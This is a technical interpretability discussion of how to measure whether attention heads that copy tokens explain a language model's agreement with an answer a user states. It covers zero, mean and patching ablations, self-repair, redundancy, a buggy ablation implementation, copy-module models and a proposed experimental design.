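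The evidence for the head in layer 30 is weaker than it first appears, because it depends on the type of ablation. Jain and colleagues singled out this head because zeroing it changed the output 13 to 23 times as much as replacing its output with an average did. A ratio that high suggests that the average does almost as well as the real output. The head's contribution would then be nearly constant, and zeroing it would mostly show that the model relies on that constant. They instead take a high ratio to mean that the head carries information the average can't replace. The head may still matter, since it was somewhat selective, with more than twice the effect for one of the three characters as for the other two.

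To check whether a list of copying heads is incomplete, a researcher can use several methods to choose nested lists of increasing length. The researcher then removes the heads on each list and plots how much the model still agrees with the stated answer. If the curve flattens well before the model starts to break down, the heads removed by that point probably account for most of the copying that those methods can detect. The test provides little evidence about copying routes that none of the methods detects.

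### Later layers that compensate

Removing a head changes what every later layer receives. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer partly compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the probability of whichever token is currently most likely. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't needed to produce them.

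McDougall and colleagues looked at which heads do the compensating. They used sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary hands something over. Each sentence stops just before the recipient's name, and GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "John". Three heads copy the name to the output. After removing them, the researchers compared each later head's contribution to John's lead before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$), and calculated its share of the compensation as

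$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Two suppressing heads accounted for 39%, because with nothing copying "John", they had less to suppress. Other heads acted as backups. Once the usual copying heads were gone, they attended to the name more and raised its logit.

These two kinds of compensation affect the measurement differently. Suppose (with invented numbers) that copying heads add 3 to the logit of B, the stated answer, and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the copying heads lowers the logit by only 2, because the suppression disappears as well. That is the right figure for how much the model's agreement depends on copying, since suppression is part of how the intact model handles a copied token, but it underestimates how much the copying heads themselves add. A backup head may contribute nothing to the normal answer and start copying only after the removal,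 so the experiment would underestimate both.

Suppressing heads also complicate the choice of which heads to remove. McDougall and colleagues found that, across several model families, the heads that suppress names in these sentences tend to be those that match a prefix and then lower the logit of the token that followed it. A list chosen only by prefix matching may therefore contain both copiers and suppressors, and removing them all could leave agreement almost unchanged.

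Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation for a removed head is incomplete and noisy, and sometimes restores more than the removal took away. Researchers therefore cannot correct for it by assuming a fixed fraction. One cause, separate from backup heads, is the final normalisation step. It divides the residual stream by its overall size, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, everything left in it has a larger effect on the output. The paper also describes neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and stop doing so when that output is missing.

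Researchers can address this by measuring the effect twice, once letting later components respond freely to the removal and once freezing them at their original outputs. In the invented example with suppression, the free run gives 2 and the frozen run gives 3. The difference shows how much the later layers reacted, but not whether they stopped suppressing or started copying. Finding that out requires examining the individual heads, as McDougall and colleagues did.

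### Effects that do not add up

Compensation makes it risky to remove one group of heads at a time. Suppose that a stated answer shifts the log-odds by 2.4, and that two sets of heads can both copy it, each largely covering for the other. All the numbers here are invented:

| Heads removed | Remaining effect | Fall | Apparent copied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | – | – |
| First set | 1.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
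| Second set | 1.7 | 0.7 | 29% |
| Both sets | 0.4 | 2.0 | 83% |

A researcher who removed only the first set of heads would conclude that copying accounted for a quarter of the agreement. Removing each set separately and adding the results gives 54%, while removing both together gives 83%. The first set contributes 0.6 if it is removed first and 1.3 if it is removed after the second, and neither value is more correct. Kadem and Zheng make the general point that when components overlap like this, importance belongs to the combination rather than to each component.

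Adding the effects of removing each head separately can also overcount. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so removing either one breaks the circuit. If the circuit contributes 1.2 of a total shift of 2.4, removing either head lowers the shift by 1.2, and so does removing both. The separate results add up to 2.4, so copying would appear to account for the whole shift instead of half of it.

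Jain and colleagues report that, in a real model, the effect of removing two heads together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. They removed heads singly and in pairs and measured the change in output using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Removing one pair together changed the output 1.74 times as much as the sum of the separate changes. For another pair, the joint change was 0.004, while the separate changes summed to 0.019.

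They call the first pair synergistic and the second redundant, meaning that its heads can substitute for each other. Neither label follows from the numbers. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits. If two heads make the same shift and the shifts add, removing both therefore produces twice the sum of their separate effects, so the first pair's ratio of 1.74 doesn't require synergy. In the second pair, at least one head must have had an effect of 0.0095 or more by itself, so removing its partner as well undid most of the damage. If the heads backed each other up, removing the second would have added to the damage, as in the table above. The result fits better with two heads that push in opposite directions.

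Using log-odds avoids the problem with squares but not the problem of redundancy. The only way to account for redundancy is to remove the sets of heads in every combination, which gives a range of effects instead of a single value. This is easy for two or three sets but impossible for hundreds of separate heads.

### What to put in place of a head's output

"Removing" a head always means replacing its output with something else. The options answer different questions:

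- Zero ablation uses zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation, which is a form of activation patching, uses its output on a matched prompt that differs in one respect.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant gives the model the lowest loss.

The names vary between papers, and some writers also use "resample" for the matched version. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the last option and compared it with the others. Li and Janson computed their averages from 20,000 samples, separately for each token position, and left the first position alone because its activation doesn't depend on the input.

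*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a head normally writes a large constant that later layers rely on, zeroing it gives those layers an input unlike anything from training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that pruning a model by zeroing components required keeping more of them to preserve performance than pruning with mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average. Halawi and colleagues name the same problem with zeroing as a possible reason why removing heads did not close the whole gap, and suggest trying averages next.

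For a stated answer, the choice can change the conclusion completely. Take an invented head that contributes 1.0 to B's lead over D when a user says "I think the answer is B":

| Replacement | Contribution left | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average over ordinary prompts | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Output on a random prompt | 0.4 on average | 0.6 on average |
| Constant with the lowest loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
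| Same question, no mention of B as an answer | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Same question, neutral mention of B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last two rows are the most informative. The head contributes 0.1 with no mention, 0.8 with a neutral mention and 1.0 with an endorsement, so most of its contribution comes from the mention. Zeroing the head gives the largest number but mixes all three parts together. Replacing the head's output with its average gives a result that depends on which prompts were averaged. If those prompts all contain opinions, with the letters equally common, the replacement keeps the head's general response to a stated answer and removes only the information about which letter was stated.

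### General damage and faulty removals

An ablation can reduce agreement with a stated answer just by making the model worse. Suppose that removing some heads halves every difference between logits. The right answer's lead without any statement halves, and so does the stated answer's effect on the log-odds, from 2.4 to 1.2. That drop could be mistaken for evidence that half of the agreement came from copying, although the ablation did nothing specific to copying. Comparing prompts with and without the statement under the same ablation doesn't catch this error, because the damage shrinks the difference between them. Dividing each effect by the typical size of the same model's leads, whether intact or ablated, would catch it.

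Sometimes the code doesn't remove the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 Small. An attention block computes each head's output separately, places the outputs side by side, and then mixes them with a final matrix. To remove one head, the code has to zero that head's slice before the mixing. The faulty code zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards, which removed a small part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

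Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of four common words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In a second, smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. The output doesn't reveal the error, because the faulty version also produces a ranking with some heads at the top.

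In the correct version, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws in either comparison had as large an effect as the chosen five. But three of the five are in the first layer, where a head cannot match prefixes, so they matter for copying without being induction heads.

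Removing the heads also affects tasks other than copying. The model already got every simple addition wrong, so accuracy could not reveal any damage, but the log-probability of the correct sum fell by about 0.27. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, and removing random heads produced a difference at least that large in 7.8% of draws. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random heads matched or exceeded it in 27.4% of draws. Huang concludes that the heads reliably affect the copying task, but that their effect may not be specific to copying.

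Counts of changed answers in tests of agreement have the same weakness, which is another reason to measure log-odds.

Good controls can account for most of the general damage caused by removing heads. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers shows how much effect any removal of that size would have, and log-probabilities on ordinary text and unrelated questions show whether the model still works in general. These controls can't rule out damage confined to the relevant skill. For example, the model might agree with the user less because it lost the ability to connect an option letter with the user's statement about it.

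### Models with a separate copy module

All these difficulties arise because copying is spread across heads that share one residual stream. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models that have a dedicated module for copying. Copying is common enough in training to justify the module, since about 60% of tokens in their web text had appeared earlier in their context of roughly 4,000 tokens.

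The new module, which they call a copy-paste head, is not an ordinary attention head. It sits at the output and assigns a weight $\alpha(\tau)$ to each earlier position $\tau$. Adding up the weights of all positions that contain the same token gives a probability for that token, and the model mixes the result with its usual prediction:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau:\ x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau), \qquad p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

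The gate $\lambda$ is the probability of using the copy module at this step. The model learns when to use the module from ordinary next-token training, without separate instruction about what to copy.

On the planet prompt, this would allow a calculation that is impossible in Llama. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, the usual prediction gives B a probability of 0.2, and the module puts a weight of 0.5 on the "B" in the statement and 0.1 on the "B" in the list of options. (These numbers are invented.) Then B has a total probability of

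$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32$$

of which 0.15 comes from pointing at the statement, 0.03 from pointing at the list and 0.14 from the usual prediction. Setting $\lambda$ to zero would remove the module's contribution exactly. No later layer exists to compensate.

But the 0.15 measures only what came through the module, not why the module pointed at "B". The module computes its weights and its gate from the network's final vectors, which can contain everything earlier layers have computed about the speaker and the claim. It might point at "B" because a professor endorsed it, but not point at the same letter in a rejected answer. The 0.15 would then include use of evidence. To measure how much of it was plain copying, an experimenter would still need to compare assertions, rejections and neutral mentions.

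The usual route also still does some copying. On a test with repeated random tokens, the networks behind the copy modules still had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in otherwise matched ordinary models. So 0.15 could be too low as well as too high.

The results might not carry over to ordinary models, because training with a copy module changes how the rest of the network copies. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and base models of that size may not handle lettered questions well. Godey and Artzi did not test how often the models agree with stated answers. They released the models with ordinary counterparts trained on the same data, so it would be easy to check whether moving copying into a separate module changes this.

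### A design that gives a range

For existing base models, the most promising approach combines matched prompts with patching. It needs at least three versions of each question, with a wrong letter chosen at random:

- a filler sentence that names no option ($L_0$)
- a neutral mention of the letter ($L_M$)
- an opinion that endorses it ($L_O$)

As before, $L$ is the log-odds of the stated answer against the right one. The sentences should have the same number of tokens so that positions line up. The words just before the letter should be the same in the mention and the opinion, so that neither gives induction heads a better match. A fourth version that rejects the letter would show whether the heads respond to the token or to the claim.

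The experimenter would identify the copying heads without using these questions, from repeated random tokens for induction heads, single random words for entrainment heads and multi-token words for concept-level heads. They would then set any cut-offs on half of the questions and take all the results from the other half, preferably worded differently.

Patching can then replace zeroing. Write $L_{O \leftarrow M}$ for the log-odds in the opinion prompt when the chosen heads have their outputs from the neutral mention, and similarly for the other pairs. Three quantities matter:

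$$\underbrace{L_O - L_{O \leftarrow M}}_{\text{endorsement carried by the heads}} \qquad \underbrace{L_M - L_{M \leftarrow 0}}_{\text{mention effect lost without them}} \qquad \underbrace{L_{0 \leftarrow M} - L_0}_{\text{mention effect they can produce}}$$

The first test checks whether the heads only copy. A pure copying head has the same output whether the text mentions B or endorses it, so patching its output from the neutral mention into the opinion prompt should change nothing. If agreement falls substantially, some of the listed heads carry information about endorsement, and their effect would have been mistaken for copying if the heads had only been zeroed.

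The second and third quantities both measure copying by the heads. The second, which takes the mention out of the heads, tends to be too low when other components can make up for its loss. The third, which puts the mention into the heads on a prompt without one, avoids that problem but may be too high, since the heads may duplicate work that other components also do. For example, let the total effect be 2.4 and the mention effect 1.2, as in the earlier planet example. If the three quantities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the heads carry almost no endorsement, and their copying accounts for between 21% and 38% of the total. The mention effect is 50% of the total, so at least 12 percentage points come from either copying by unlisted components or something else that a mention does.

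The experimenter would repeat all of this for each list of heads and every combination of lists, and compare the results with random sets from the same layers. Each random set needs its own runs with all its heads removed together, because Huang's random draws averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time. Those averages are enough for judging single heads but can't reveal redundancy within a set. Running the patched model on ordinary text and on questions with no statement would show whether it still worked normally.

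Most of what this experiment needs already exists. Yao and colleagues have data on neutral mentions and opinions for 13 models, and several of those models have public weights and published lists of heads. One ambiguity would remain, because a neutral mention can also work as a hint, and the same heads might respond to the hint. Repeating the patching with a randomly chosen letter would remove most of the hint about the right answer, but not the hint about what the writer will say next.
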